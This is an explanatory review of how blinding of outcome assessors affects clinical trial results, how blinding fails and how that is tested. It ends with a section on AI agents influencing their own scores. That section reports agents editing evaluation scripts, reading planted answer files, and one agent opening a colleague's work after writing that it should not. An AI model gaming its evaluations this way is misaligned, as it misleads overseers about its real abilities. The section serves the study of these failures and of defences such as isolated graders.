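| Outcome assessors | Subjective, reported by observers | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

All five averages are close to 1, and their intervals all include 1. The estimate for outcome assessors is the most precise. Its interval is consistent with unblinded assessors exaggerating odds ratios by up to 14% on average, or understating the benefit by a similar amount, but it excludes the 36% exaggeration found in trials with two assessors.

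Observer bias, if present, should be larger for outcomes that require more judgement. Two researchers who had not seen the results scored each outcome's subjectivity. Heart rate scored low, a superficial wound infection in the middle and a depression scale high. The ROR was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes (interval 0.71 to 1.21), 1.05 for those in the middle (0.83 to 1.38) and 1.10 for the most subjective (0.75 to 1.63). The averages rise with subjectivity, whereas observer bias would make them fall, but the intervals are too wide to indicate a trend either way.

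The result for assessors was also stable. Adjusting separately for allocation concealment, missing data, trial size and the blinding of patients gave RORs between 1.02 and 1.04. Leaving out the trials whose blinding was unclear gave 1.01 again.

MetaBLIND and BRANDO found different results even when they made the same comparison. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, Moustgaard and colleagues estimated an ROR of 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44) for trials that were not double-blind, whereas BRANDO estimated 0.77 for subjective outcomes of all kinds. MetaBLIND's null result therefore cannot be due only to analyzing assessors separately from patients and doctors. The trials themselves, or the way researchers classified them, must also differ.

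Moustgaard and colleagues wrote that the lack of a major average effect was "surprising to us". They offered three possible explanations without choosing among them: blinding matters less than researchers believe, the meta-epidemiological method is unreliable, or the estimates are too imprecise. They asked other researchers to repeat the study and advised trialists to keep blinding wherever feasible.

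### Reviews and replications since MetaBLIND

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) searched the literature up to May 2022 and found 47 studies of blinding, 41 of which compared different trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, 12 studies that compared trials with and without blinded assessors gave a pooled ROR of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). Pitre and colleagues had little confidence in this figure. Nearly all the studies in their review were at high risk of bias, mainly because they had not adjusted for differences between the trials or had not published a plan in advance. The only adjusted estimate for assessors, from MetaBLIND, was 1.04.

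Three studies comparing blinded with unblinded assessment within the same trials gave an estimate of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which Pitre and colleagues rated as moderately certain. One of the three covered tumour response in cancer trials, where doctors follow a manual, which may help explain why this estimate is closer to 1 than the estimate of 0.64. Pitre and colleagues based their ratings on whether the bias was at least 10%, and would have rated some of the evidence as more certain if they had asked only whether there was any bias.

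A second review, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024), reached a much firmer conclusion from 41 studies. It reported an ROR of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, with a rating of high certainty. For unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes, the ROR was 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48).

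Wang and colleagues pooled between-trial and within-trial comparisons separately, and their largest estimate appears to come from the within-trial comparisons. An earlier review of 12 trials that had randomised patients to blinded and unblinded sub-studies found a bias of 0.56 standard deviations (0.41 to 0.71), which converts to an odds ratio of exactly 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48). The figure of 0.69 for assessors is also much closer to the results of trials with two assessors than to MetaBLIND's. If it comes from the same kind of evidence, Wang and colleagues' review confirms that the two designs give different results but does not overturn MetaBLIND.

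The closest replication of MetaBLIND covers acupuncture. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, analysed 96 meta-analyses with 1,012 trials. The ROR for unblinded assessors was 0.98 (0.77 to 1.24) for yes-or-no subjective outcomes. For outcomes measured on scales, unblinded assessors were associated with a benefit 0.13 standard deviations larger, with an interval from 0.45 larger to 0.18 smaller.

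The two designs can also be compared within acupuncture, though for blinding of patients rather than assessors. Trials that randomised acupuncture patients to blinded and unblinded sub-studies found that lack of blinding inflated the benefit by 0.63 standard deviations. Long and colleagues, comparing separate trials, found an inflation of 0.38 standard deviations for outcomes that patients reported on a scale. Their interval ran from an inflation of 0.96 to a reduction of 0.20, so it is consistent with both a very large bias and none. They note that blinding is difficult in acupuncture trials and suggest separating the trials in which it succeeded from those in which it failed.

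*Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* compared dental trials that blinded patients, assessors and care providers with dental trials that did not. Treatment effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger (0.03 to 0.25) in the trials without this blinding, but the comparison does not show which group's knowledge of the treatment mattered.

### Harms of medicines

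Most of this research concerns the benefits of treatment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, studied side effects, starting from 629 meta-analyses covering 10,069 trials. To reduce confounding, they compared only trials that matched on the drug's formulation, daily dose and type of control, then grouped them by features such as patients' age and allocation concealment.

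The ROR was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for unblinded assessors across 858 trials. It was 0.68 for both unblinded patients (0.53 to 0.88) and unblinded care providers (0.53 to 0.87), each from about 80 trials. The event is a harm, so a value below 1 means drugs looked safer in the unblinded trials. The estimates for patients and providers are probably not independent, because trials usually blind both groups or neither. MetaBLIND had a similar but less certain result for harms in trials that were not double-blind, at 0.64 (0.38 to 1.04).

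The underestimate was about the same for objective harms (0.69) as for subjective ones (0.66), so Xu and colleagues suspect performance bias. For instance, patients who know what they are taking may stop or switch treatment, and doctors who know may add other treatments.

The result for assessors is weaker evidence about observer bias than its narrow interval suggests. Xu and colleagues point out that trialists may have blinded the assessment of the drug's benefits but not of its harms. Patients and doctors also report many harms, such as diarrhoea, before any assessor sees the record, so a blinded safety panel cannot remove bias already in those reports.

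### Why the two designs disagree

The estimates of 0.64 from trials with two assessors and 1.01 from MetaBLIND differ widely, but both are uncertain. Their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both are compatible with an average exaggeration of about 10%, and chance could account for part of the disagreement.

**Confounding** is the main weakness of comparisons between trials. In MetaBLIND's collection, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Such faults in the unblinded trials would normally exaggerate their benefits and make blinding look more important than it is. A null result is therefore harder to explain by confounding, but Moustgaard and colleagues describe one way it could happen. Some trials test a treatment under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control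 over whether they take it. These trials are less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. This could cancel out the exaggeration from unblinded assessment and bring the ROR back towards 1.

**Misclassification** also moves the ROR towards 1. MetaBLIND counted assessors as blinded in any placebo-controlled drug trial described as double-blind, unless the report stated otherwise, but some of these trials may not have blinded them. If the true ROR were 0.64 and a fifth of the trials in each category belonged in the other, the estimate would be about 0.77. For the estimate to reach even 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval, about a third of the trials in each category would have to be misclassified, which seems too many for a study that checked blinding so carefully.

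Assessors who work out which treatment each patient received have a similar effect, because their trials still count as blinded. If this were the only problem, about two-thirds of the blinded trials would need to have lost their blinding completely to turn 0.64 into 0.86. Lost blinding and misclassification together could explain more of the gap than either alone, but probably not all of it.

The selection of trials is a plausible part of the answer. A meta-epidemiological study can use only meta-analyses that include both blinded and unblinded trials, so it misses fields where researchers consider blinding so important that every trial is blinded, and fields where almost no trial is. Reviewers may also be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when their results look alike.

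Trials with two assessors are also unusual because most of those with yes-or-no outcomes tested procedures. In MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, only 4 of the 397 trials tested surgery, and about half tested drugs. A surgeon who has just performed a new operation may have stronger hopes for it than a doctor has for one of two tablets. MetaBLIND also defined subjective outcomes broadly enough to include heart rate and lung function. Both estimates may therefore be right for the trials they came from, and observer bias may be large in some settings and small in most.

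### The case that blinding matters less than researchers believe

In several comparisons between trials, blinding the assessor made little difference on average. Before MetaBLIND, four such studies, covering objective and subjective outcomes together, had a pooled ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). Long and colleagues' result for yes-or-no outcomes in acupuncture is almost the same. The most obvious form of confounding should have made these studies overstate the importance of blinding, yet they found no effect. Defending blinding with the trials that used two assessors also requires a reason to think that a few dozen unusual trials represent medicine as a whole.

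Blinding costs money and complicates a trial, so it matters whether this argument is correct. It is most persuasive for drug trials whose outcomes leave little room for judgement, and weaker for operations and other procedures, which MetaBLIND hardly covered. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves regard the comparisons within trials as strong evidence that lack of blinding causes considerable bias in some settings, but they cannot yet say which ones.

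### How an average near 1 can hide large biases

An average ROR near 1 could mean that unblinded assessment rarely distorts results. It could also mean that distortions in opposite directions cancel out, as they partly did when the review of time-to-event outcomes combined the retinitis trials with the others. Or most trials could have no bias while a few have a great deal.

If unblinded assessors halved the odds ratio in one trial in ten and had no effect in the other nine, the average ROR would be 0.93, well inside MetaBLIND's interval. The standard deviation of the bias would be 0.21, also within MetaBLIND's interval for κ (0.01 to 0.22). MetaBLIND therefore could not have ruled out this pattern, even though anyone relying on one of the affected trials would be badly misled about the treatment.

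The estimates of φ and κ give a rough idea of how widely the bias varies. The last column below applies the earlier formula to each study's results for subjective outcomes, as if the estimates were exact.

| Study | Average ROR | φ | κ | Range covering 95% of unblinded trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRANDO, no double blinding | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 to 1.42 |
| ROBES, lack of blinding | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.51 to 1.38 |
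| MetaBLIND, unblinded assessors | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 to 1.24 |

In BRANDO and ROBES, the bias in a single trial could more than cancel a real benefit or make a useless treatment look impressive. Savović and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of bias are unpredictable in an unblinded trial with a subjective outcome. MetaBLIND's range is narrower, but its estimates of φ and κ are very uncertain. If both were at the upper ends of their intervals, which is unlikely, the range would be 0.48 to 2.13.

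These ranges also depend on the model, which assumes that results vary at least as much in unblinded trials as in blinded ones. When Moustgaard and colleagues dropped that assumption, the average hardly changed, but results appeared, if anything, to vary less in unblinded trials. They concluded that they had too little information to tell whether lack of blinding makes results more variable.

Pitre and colleagues compare unblinded trials to studies without randomisation. Such studies often agree with randomised trials, but readers cannot reliably tell when they will, so reviewers trust them less as a group. By the same reasoning, reviewers might rate almost every unblinded trial as at high risk of bias, even if most are accurate. To find out which are accurate, Pitre and colleagues propose building experiments on blinding into ongoing trials, so that researchers can measure its effect without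 comparing one trial with another.

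## How assessors are blinded, how the blinding fails and how failure is tested

Assessors who start a trial blinded may not stay blinded. Trialists therefore need ways to hide treatment assignments from assessors and to find out when blinding has failed.

### Keeping the treatment from the assessor

In drug trials, the manufacturer does much of the blinding by making a placebo that looks and tastes like the drug. Patients then can't easily tell which one they are taking, so they have less to reveal to assessors. The placebo in *Chinese herbal medicine Shenqi compound for early intervention*, a trial protocol, contains bitters and food colouring to match the herbal granules. Participants could still open a capsule, so under *Study protocol for statin web-based investigation of side effects (StatinWISE)*, they are asked to swallow theirs whole.

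Talking therapies rarely have a placebo this convincing. Patients and therapists usually know who is getting the therapy, so the outcome assessor is often the only person the trialists can blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) examined 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Forty-four had blinded assessors, but only 27 of those explained how the team kept them blinded.

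| What the team did | Leak it guards against | Trials (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked patients not to mention their treatment, or had someone else collect revealing answers | Patients who talk | 16 |
| Replaced an assessor who had learned a patient's treatment, or had a new rater score a recording | Further assessments by someone who knows | 11 |
| Put assessors and therapists in different places, or limited what they discussed | Conversation within the team | 9 |
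| Gave revealing tasks, such as telling patients their assignment, to unblinded staff | The assessor's other duties | 8 |
| Kept therapy notes and treatment data out of assessors' reach | Trial records | 6 |

Asking patients not to reveal their treatment takes almost no effort, but a patient who means to comply may still mention a technique learned in therapy. Some questionnaires can also lead patients to reveal it, such as those that ask which health services they have used. O'Keeffe suggests that an unblinded researcher or an online form should collect these answers.

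If a patient reveals the treatment, bringing in a new assessor protects only the later assessments. The teams in two of the trials recorded the assessments, so they could also mask the revealing passage and have a blinded rater assess the recording. But as with the telephone interviews in MR CLEAN, any influence the first assessor had on the patient's answers would remain.

Working in the building where participants receive therapy can also unblind assessors. When a trial compares therapy with a waiting list, an assessor who sees a participant arrive for a session knows which group that person is in, so one team paid attention even to room bookings. Blinding is harder for small teams, where the researcher who assesses outcomes may also have to interview patients about the therapy, or listen to recorded sessions to check that therapists followed the manual. If nobody else can do that work,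 the team can at least delay it until they have collected all the outcomes.

Eleven of the 27 trials described only one kind of precaution. Two described all five kinds in the table and also kept track of unblinding. The others may have done more than they published, since O'Keeffe read only the main reports and their supplements.

Blinding the staff also achieves less when patients rate themselves. In 26 of the 52 trials, the main outcome was a questionnaire that patients filled in about their own symptoms. The patient is then the outcome assessor and usually knows which treatment they received. A blinded researcher who hands over the form is less likely to steer the answers, but the patient's hopes can still affect them.

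### Clues from the treatment itself

Separate offices and locked files don't keep an assessor blinded when a dressing or surgical scar reveals the treatment. To prevent this, the assessor can work from photographs that don't show the dressing or scar.

Side effects are harder to hide, and they become more obvious as the dose rises. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants took a placebo, 10 micrograms and 20 micrograms of LSD in different sessions. At the end of the 20-microgram session, 61% correctly identified the dose, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. For the 10-microgram dose the figure was 38%, which was not distinguishable from chance.

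Patients do not always recognise a drug from its side effects. Müller-Vahl, Jakubovski and colleagues (2022), in *Implications for blinding in clinical trials with THC-containing cannabinoids*, cite an analysis of three multiple sclerosis trials of nabiximols, a cannabis extract sprayed into the mouth, in which the drug's typical side effects had not revealed the treatment to the 666 patients. The psychoactive effects are mild or absent at the usual doses, and the manufacturer adds peppermint to mask the taste.

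In trials of psychedelics, by contrast, blinding often fails. *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers* (Giroday, 2026) describes a University of Toronto review of 112 randomised trials, only 33 of which had checked whether the blinding held. It failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, and for up to 85% in placebo-controlled trials of MDMA. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2024, partly because of this problem.

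Some trialists give the control group a substance with noticeable effects of its own, such as the vitamin niacin, but this does not reliably work. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* mentions a trial with a niacin control in which staff still identified the treatment in 28 of 29 cases. Trialists can also make participants less sure what effects to look for. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, the researchers told participants that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a stimulant, although the only options were psilocybin and placebo.

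A Swedish trial tested whether its patients and its outcome assessor could guess who had received which treatment. Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, gave 35 patients either psilocybin or niacin. They excluded anyone who had used psychedelics before and told patients not to reveal their guesses about the treatment. On day 8, a blinded rater found that depression scores had fallen by 7.3 points more in the psilocybin group. The rater also guessed the treatment correctly for 27 of 34 patients (12 of 17 on psilocybin and 15 of 17 on niacin). A year after treatment, 32 of the 33 patients who answered guessed correctly. The rater evidently knew less than the patients did, but still guessed much better than chance.

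Researchers disagree about how much unblinding should count against psychedelics. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) treats psychedelic trials as effectively open-label, so it compares them with antidepressant trials in which patients also knew their treatment. Vanderijst, Faillie and colleagues (2026) suggest that the debate may reflect a double standard. They point out that participants in other trials often guess their treatment too, but researchers rarely check, and regulators don't usually treat it as a barrier to approval.

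### Staff and patients who find out on purpose

In the mid-1990s, surgeons in Britain and Ireland were comparing a new hernia operation with the standard one. They took each patient's assignment from a numbered, sealed envelope. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the organisers noticed that patients in the new-operation group were suspiciously young. For three clinicians, the age gap was far too large to be plausibly due to chance. Their patients' median ages were 57, 33 and 47 in the new-operation group, and 72, 69 and 72 in the control group. The clinicians may have thought the new operation unsuitable for older, frailer people because it was likely to need a longer anaesthetic.

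The envelopes also showed signs of interference. One surgeon had never used numbers 3, 11 and 16, and had used others out of order. The organisers switched to a central telephone line, which gave out an assignment only after the clinician had supplied the patient's details, and the age gap disappeared. The organisers also left the three clinicians' patients out of the final analysis.

This was a failure of allocation concealment rather than of blinding, but it shows how far well-meaning staff will go to get round a trial's rules. *Planning a clinical research study* describes junior doctors with a more mundane motive. They held envelopes up to a bright light to find out the next assignment because they wanted to avoid bothering their seniors late at night with the more complicated of the two treatments.

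Nobody knows how common this is. In a survey that Kennedy and colleagues cite, 16% of clinicians who had recruited for trials kept a log of past assignments to help them predict future ones. In another, described in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, 30 of 268 respondents gave details of trials in which staff had deciphered the assignments or nobody had concealed them, 14 of them from personal experience. That survey spread through mailing lists and forwarded emails, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Staff apparently subverted even a central telephone service in one trial that Kennedy and colleagues mention, probably because the assignments came in a predictable order.

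Patients have reasons to find out which treatment they are getting. Patient Worthy's *The Fate of Double-Blind Clinical Trials* (2019) reports that participants in a 1980s trial of the drug AZT took their pills to chemists for analysis and left the trial if they had the placebo. According to the article, the sponsors then ended the trial early and the Food and Drug Administration reconsidered its testing standard. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how many participants did this and what resulted.

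Müller-Vahl and colleagues have better evidence from their own trial of nabiximols for tics. A participant told his doctor that he had worked out his treatment with a shop-bought urine test for THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. The researchers had not foreseen this and had never asked participants not to test themselves. They interviewed 53 of the 54 people treated at their centre and checked the answers against what participants had said at earlier visits. Three had tested themselves during treatment and three afterwards. Four had become unblinded by accident during treatment, two of them when police tested them at traffic stops. One person belonged to two of these groups, so there were nine people in all.

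Only 18 of those interviewed knew that such a test could reveal their treatment, and six of the 54 participants had used one. As more people learn about these tests, more participants may use them. The team protected the trial to some extent by changing raters where possible after an unblinding and sending videos of the tics to blinded outsiders. For future trials, Müller-Vahl and colleagues recommend discussing the tests openly and having participants agree in writing not to test themselves. This could give some participants the idea, but the researchers expect the public to learn about the tests anyway.

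### The Bang and James indices

To test whether blinding has held, trialists usually ask the blinded person to guess each patient's treatment. The answers can be "treated", "control" or "don't know". The Bang index summarises them separately for each group:

Bang index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers in the group

Bang's blinding index runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. A value of 0 means right and wrong answers are equally common. Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of adequate blinding, though some accept values from −0.3 to 0.3.

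The James index gives one figure for the whole trial. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, set out the full formula, which for two groups simplifies to:

James index = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *W* / (2*E*)

*D* is the share of all answers that were "don't know". *W* is the share of actual guesses that were wrong, and *E* is the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to the real treatment. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". Researchers usually conclude that blinding was inadequate if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.5.

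Suppose an assessor gives these answers about 100 treated patients and 100 controls:

| Assessor's answer | Treated patients | Control patients |
|---|---|---|
| "Treated" | 50 | 30 |
| "Control" | 20 | 40 |
| "Don't know" | 30 | 30 |

The Bang index is (50 − 20) / 100, or 0.30, for the treated group and (40 − 30) / 100, or 0.10, for the controls. The assessor seems to know something about the treated patients' assignment. For the James index, *D* is 60/200, or 0.30. Of the 140 guesses, 50 were wrong, so *W* is 0.36. With *E* at 0.50, the index is 0.55, which looks acceptable.

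If the trialists had pressed the assessor for an answer, and the 30 "don't knows" in each group had split evenly between "treated" and "control", the Bang indices would still have been 0.30 and 0.10, but the James index would have fallen to 0.40. The trial would have appeared to have lost its blinding, although the assessor knew no more than before.

This sensitivity matters because the number of "don't knows" depends on how staff ask the question. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, compared two sites in a heart trial whose patients had just undergone a real or sham procedure. At one site 29% answered "don't know", compared with 72% at the other. Petroff and colleagues would remove the "don't know" option. They also object that the James index reaches 1 when everyone guesses wrongly, even though that would mean something had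 systematically misled people.

Their own index is the share of the treated group that the assessor guesses is on the treatment, minus the share of the control group that the assessor guesses is on it. In the example with forced guesses, the assessor guessed that 65 of the 100 treated patients and 45 of the 100 controls were on the treatment, so the index is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

The choice of index reflects a disagreement about what blinding should achieve. In one acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues discuss, 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 36 of 45 who had a sham version. The Bang indices are 0.50 and −0.60, which look like failure in both groups. Petroff and colleagues consider the blinding successful because patients' beliefs did not depend on what they had received. Their standard seems the better one for outcome assessors. An assessor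 who thinks everyone is on the new treatment may rate all the patients too generously, but this bias largely cancels out when the groups are compared.

Most participants in both groups can also make the same guess, but in different proportions. In *Safety and Efficacy of Repeated Low-Dose LSD for ADHD Treatment in Adults*, 21 of 22 participants on LSD thought they had received it, as did 16 of 24 on placebo. Only 63% of all participants guessed correctly, but the Bang indices are 0.91 for LSD and −0.33 for placebo, and Petroff and colleagues' index is 0.29.

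Few trials ask assessors to guess which treatment participants received. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* (Muñoz Laguna, Nyantakyi and colleagues, 2024) describes one that did, in which 24 graduate students received either a brief back massage or a light touch. The students who had the massage often recognised it, with a Bang index of 0.55. The three assessors who measured how far the students could bend appear to have stayed blinded, with indices of 0.09 for the massage group and −0.10 for the light-touch group. One of the three answered "don't know" every time.

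A much larger 2023 American trial compared initial interpretations of ultrasound scans by an AI system with those by sonographers, the specialists who perform the scans. Cardiologists guessed which had produced each interpretation. By Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang's count, they were right about 557 of the AI's 1,740 interpretations, wrong about 427 and unsure about the rest. The Bang index was 0.07 for the AI's interpretations and 0.09 for the sonographers'. With so many answers, even these small values are distinguishable from zero, but they suggest that knowledge of the source could have had little effect on the result.

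### Why a correct guess is hard to interpret

An assessor can often guess who received the treatment even if nobody has revealed it. Suppose a treatment works, and 60 of 100 treated patients improve, compared with 30 of 100 controls. A perfectly blinded assessor who expects the treatment to work might guess that everyone who improved had received it, and would be right about 60 treated patients and 70 controls. The Bang indices would be 0.20 for the treated group and 0.40 for the controls, and the second is well above the usual cut-off for unblinding.

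The same figures could come from an assessor who had learned which treatment each patient received and therefore recorded more improvement in treated patients. In both cases the guesses match the recorded outcomes, so the match doesn't reveal whether the guess or the outcome came first. This is the main objection to guess tests and the reason O'Keeffe regards them as problematic.

In the Swedish psilocybin trial, eight psilocybin patients and two niacin patients were in remission on day 8. A rater who guessed "psilocybin" for those ten and "niacin" for everyone else would have been right about 8 of the 17 psilocybin patients and 15 of the 17 niacin patients. The actual rater was right about 12 psilocybin patients and 15 niacin patients. Recovery alone could therefore explain the niacin figure. The four extra correct guesses in the psilocybin group might reflect leaked information about treatment,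 or patients who had improved noticeably without reaching remission.

Petroff and colleagues propose testing the blinding early, after a leak could have happened but before the treatment has had time to work. This works better for testing patients than assessors. An assessor who first meets a patient at the final visit has no basis for a guess before then, and an early test would miss anything the patient lets slip during that visit.

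O'Keeffe prefers to have assessors record each time they learn a patient's treatment. Hunches about who improved don't distort this record, and the team can use it to see when an assessor needs replacing. But it depends on assessors noticing that they have learned the treatment and admitting it. In the nabiximols trial, two participants denied in the interview that they had tested themselves, after earlier telling staff that they had.

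Trialists can also ask people why they guessed as they did. Petroff and colleagues do this in their heart trial, and have found that patients sometimes say they know something for certain when they are really guessing or reading a signal in an unlikely way. Reasons are still useful when they point to a specific leak, such as "she mentioned her therapist", rather than a general impression, such as "he seemed much better".

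None of these methods measures how much bias a leak caused. An assessor who knows every patient's treatment may still score the patients fairly, and another may be swayed by a mistaken guess. A poor result on a guess test is a reason to look for leaks and to give more weight to outcomes that need little judgement, but it doesn't provide enough information to correct the estimated treatment effect.

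### What trials report

Under CONSORT, authors should state whom they blinded and, O'Keeffe notes, how they did it. A trial can meet both requirements without checking whether the blinding lasted. Of the 44 psychological trials with blinded assessors, 17 did not describe their blinding methods. Twelve mentioned checking whether assessors had stayed blinded. Five of these had assessors record any unblinding, four asked them to guess which treatment participants had received, and three did both.

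Checks of blinding seem to be uncommon elsewhere too. The Toronto review found them in 33 of 112 psychedelic trials, and an earlier review cited in *Virtual reality and psychedelics* found them in 8 of 81 studies. Petroff and colleagues say that most randomised trials do not measure the quality of their blinding.

Poor reporting also affects the people who grade trials. In *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors*, Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues checked 8,656 judgements that Cochrane reviewers had made about 7,626 trials. In 63% of them, the reviewers' comments left it unclear whether the trial had achieved blinding. Of the 3,374 judgements of low risk, 38% did not follow Cochrane's handbook, nearly always because the comment gave too little information to support the rating. ROBES relied on judgements of this kind, so some of the trials it counted as well blinded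 may not have been.

### When baseline data predict the outcome

Blinding can also fail without any leak, if the person it is meant to restrain can predict what it hides. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (Fisher, 2022) shows this for analysts of observational studies, who have to adjust for differences between the treated and untreated groups because nobody assigns treatments at random. A popular safeguard is to hide patients' outcomes until the analysts have chosen a method, so that they cannot pick the one that gives the answer they want.

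The analysts can still see who received the treatment and baseline data such as age and smoking. Suppose that, by chance, the treated group contains more non-smokers and also more people with severe disease. Earlier research has shown that non-smokers do better and severely ill people do worse. An analyst who wants the treatment to look good can adjust for severity but not for smoking, which removes the treated group's disadvantage and keeps its advantage. The analyst needs no outcome data from the study to do this.

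Fisher compares a blinded analyst of this sort with one who can see the outcomes. Under certain assumptions, the blinded analyst's expected estimate is at least ρ times the other's, where ρ is the square root of the share of variation in outcomes that the baseline data and treatment explain. If the treatment does nothing and baseline data explain a quarter of the variation, ρ is 0.5, so hiding the outcomes removes at most half of the bias. The result assumes that the analyst deliberately seeks a large effect and knows how baseline data relate to outcomes. Fisher shows that rougher knowledge, such as from a pilot study, reduces the bias but may not remove it.

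Randomisation makes it hard to guess a patient's treatment from baseline data, but people can still use those data to predict the outcome. The clinicians in the hernia trial could see a patient's age, and younger patients tend to cope better with surgery. Once they could also find out the next assignment, they could fill the new-operation group with people likely to do well, whether or not they meant to. A blinded assessor would then have accurately recorded better results for that group. Preventing this requires concealing the assignment from the recruiter and, for analysts, committing to a method before they see the baseline data.

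## How AI agents influence their own scores

The clinicians in the hernia trial interfered with one step, the assignment of patients to operations. An AI agent can often influence more of the process used to score it, because developers may keep the scoring program among the files the agent works on or calculate the reward from the agent's own answers.

| What the agent reaches | Why the score misleads |
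|---|---|
| The code or files that compute the score | The program reports a number that doesn't match the agent's performance |
| Hidden answers | The answer is right, but the agent didn't work it out |
| The data from which developers build a learned reward | The reward favours a trait that nobody meant to encourage |
| The beliefs of the human or model that grades | The grader passes a wrong answer because it looks right |

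NVIDIA's altered clock is an example of the first route. When an agent reads hidden answers, information flows from the scoring process to the agent, much as it does when a recruiter in a trial reads the next treatment assignment. The grader scores a copied answer accurately, so recomputing the score would not reveal the copying, though it would expose an altered clock.

### Code that computes the score

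In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising images and classifying the sentiment of sentences. The agent could edit the evaluation script, which was in its folder. The researchers tested two protections. One computed the score with an untouched copy of the script kept outside the folder, and the other stopped the training program from opening the test data.

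The first experiments used scripted attacks, with 120 episodes for each model and level of protection. With no protection, tampering with the script and training on the test data always worked. Each protection stopped one attack every time but left the other fully effective, so protecting the score required both.

The researchers then asked agents simply to improve the score. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes and never opened the test data during training. Their changes inflated the score when the script was editable but did not affect it when the researchers scored with the outside copy. That protection made the typical run 25% to 31% longer.

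Some caution is warranted about the figure of one half. The two models, TinyLlama and an early Qwen, are small and old, and the benchmark counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason. Each model also ran equally often under two agent designs. A rate of exactly half could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did, but the paper pools their results.

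A study of stronger models suggests that agents hack their reward much more often when they control more of the work. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 17 models attempted 38 tasks without being told to cheat. They hacked the reward in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, where the agent also designed the experiment and reported the result, but in only 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific working program.

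### Hidden answers

The largest set of current cheating rates comes from *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Most of its tasks have three parts: an assignment that implies independent work, a clue that leads towards a reference answer, and a defined act that counts as cheating. For example, an agent has to use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken, and a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Noticing that the file exists doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read it does, even if the attempt fails.

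Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories and gave each category equal weight. The table includes five of the agents and three of the categories.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
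| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

An agent's rate in one category is a poor predictor of its rate in another. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate but opened the planted proofs in most of its attempts at mathematical research.

The software around the model also affects how often it cheats. When the researchers moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's agent software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. Telling agents not to cheat could reduce the rate substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating. These figures therefore describe how agents respond to particular planted opportunities and don't measure how often they cheat in ordinary use.

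Some agents' written reasoning makes their behavior hard to explain as an innocent mistake. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities, and a checking tool rejected seven of its designs. It wrote that using a colleague's submitted work would misrepresent its capabilities and that it shouldn't look at that work, but it opened the colleague's file in its next action.

Older models cheated less on matched tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found. Part of the increase in cheating therefore comes from newer agents exploring more thoroughly, so a later model may find a file that an earlier one missed.

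### What isolating the grader removes

One remedy is to run the grader on a separate system that the agent can't reach. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this would help by examining 456 agent runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones. Reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%), but that isn't a typical rate, because the researchers selected the runs and some came from attempts to elicit cheating. The collection is more useful for tracing how each of its 419 episodes of reward hacking worked and which safeguards would have stopped it.

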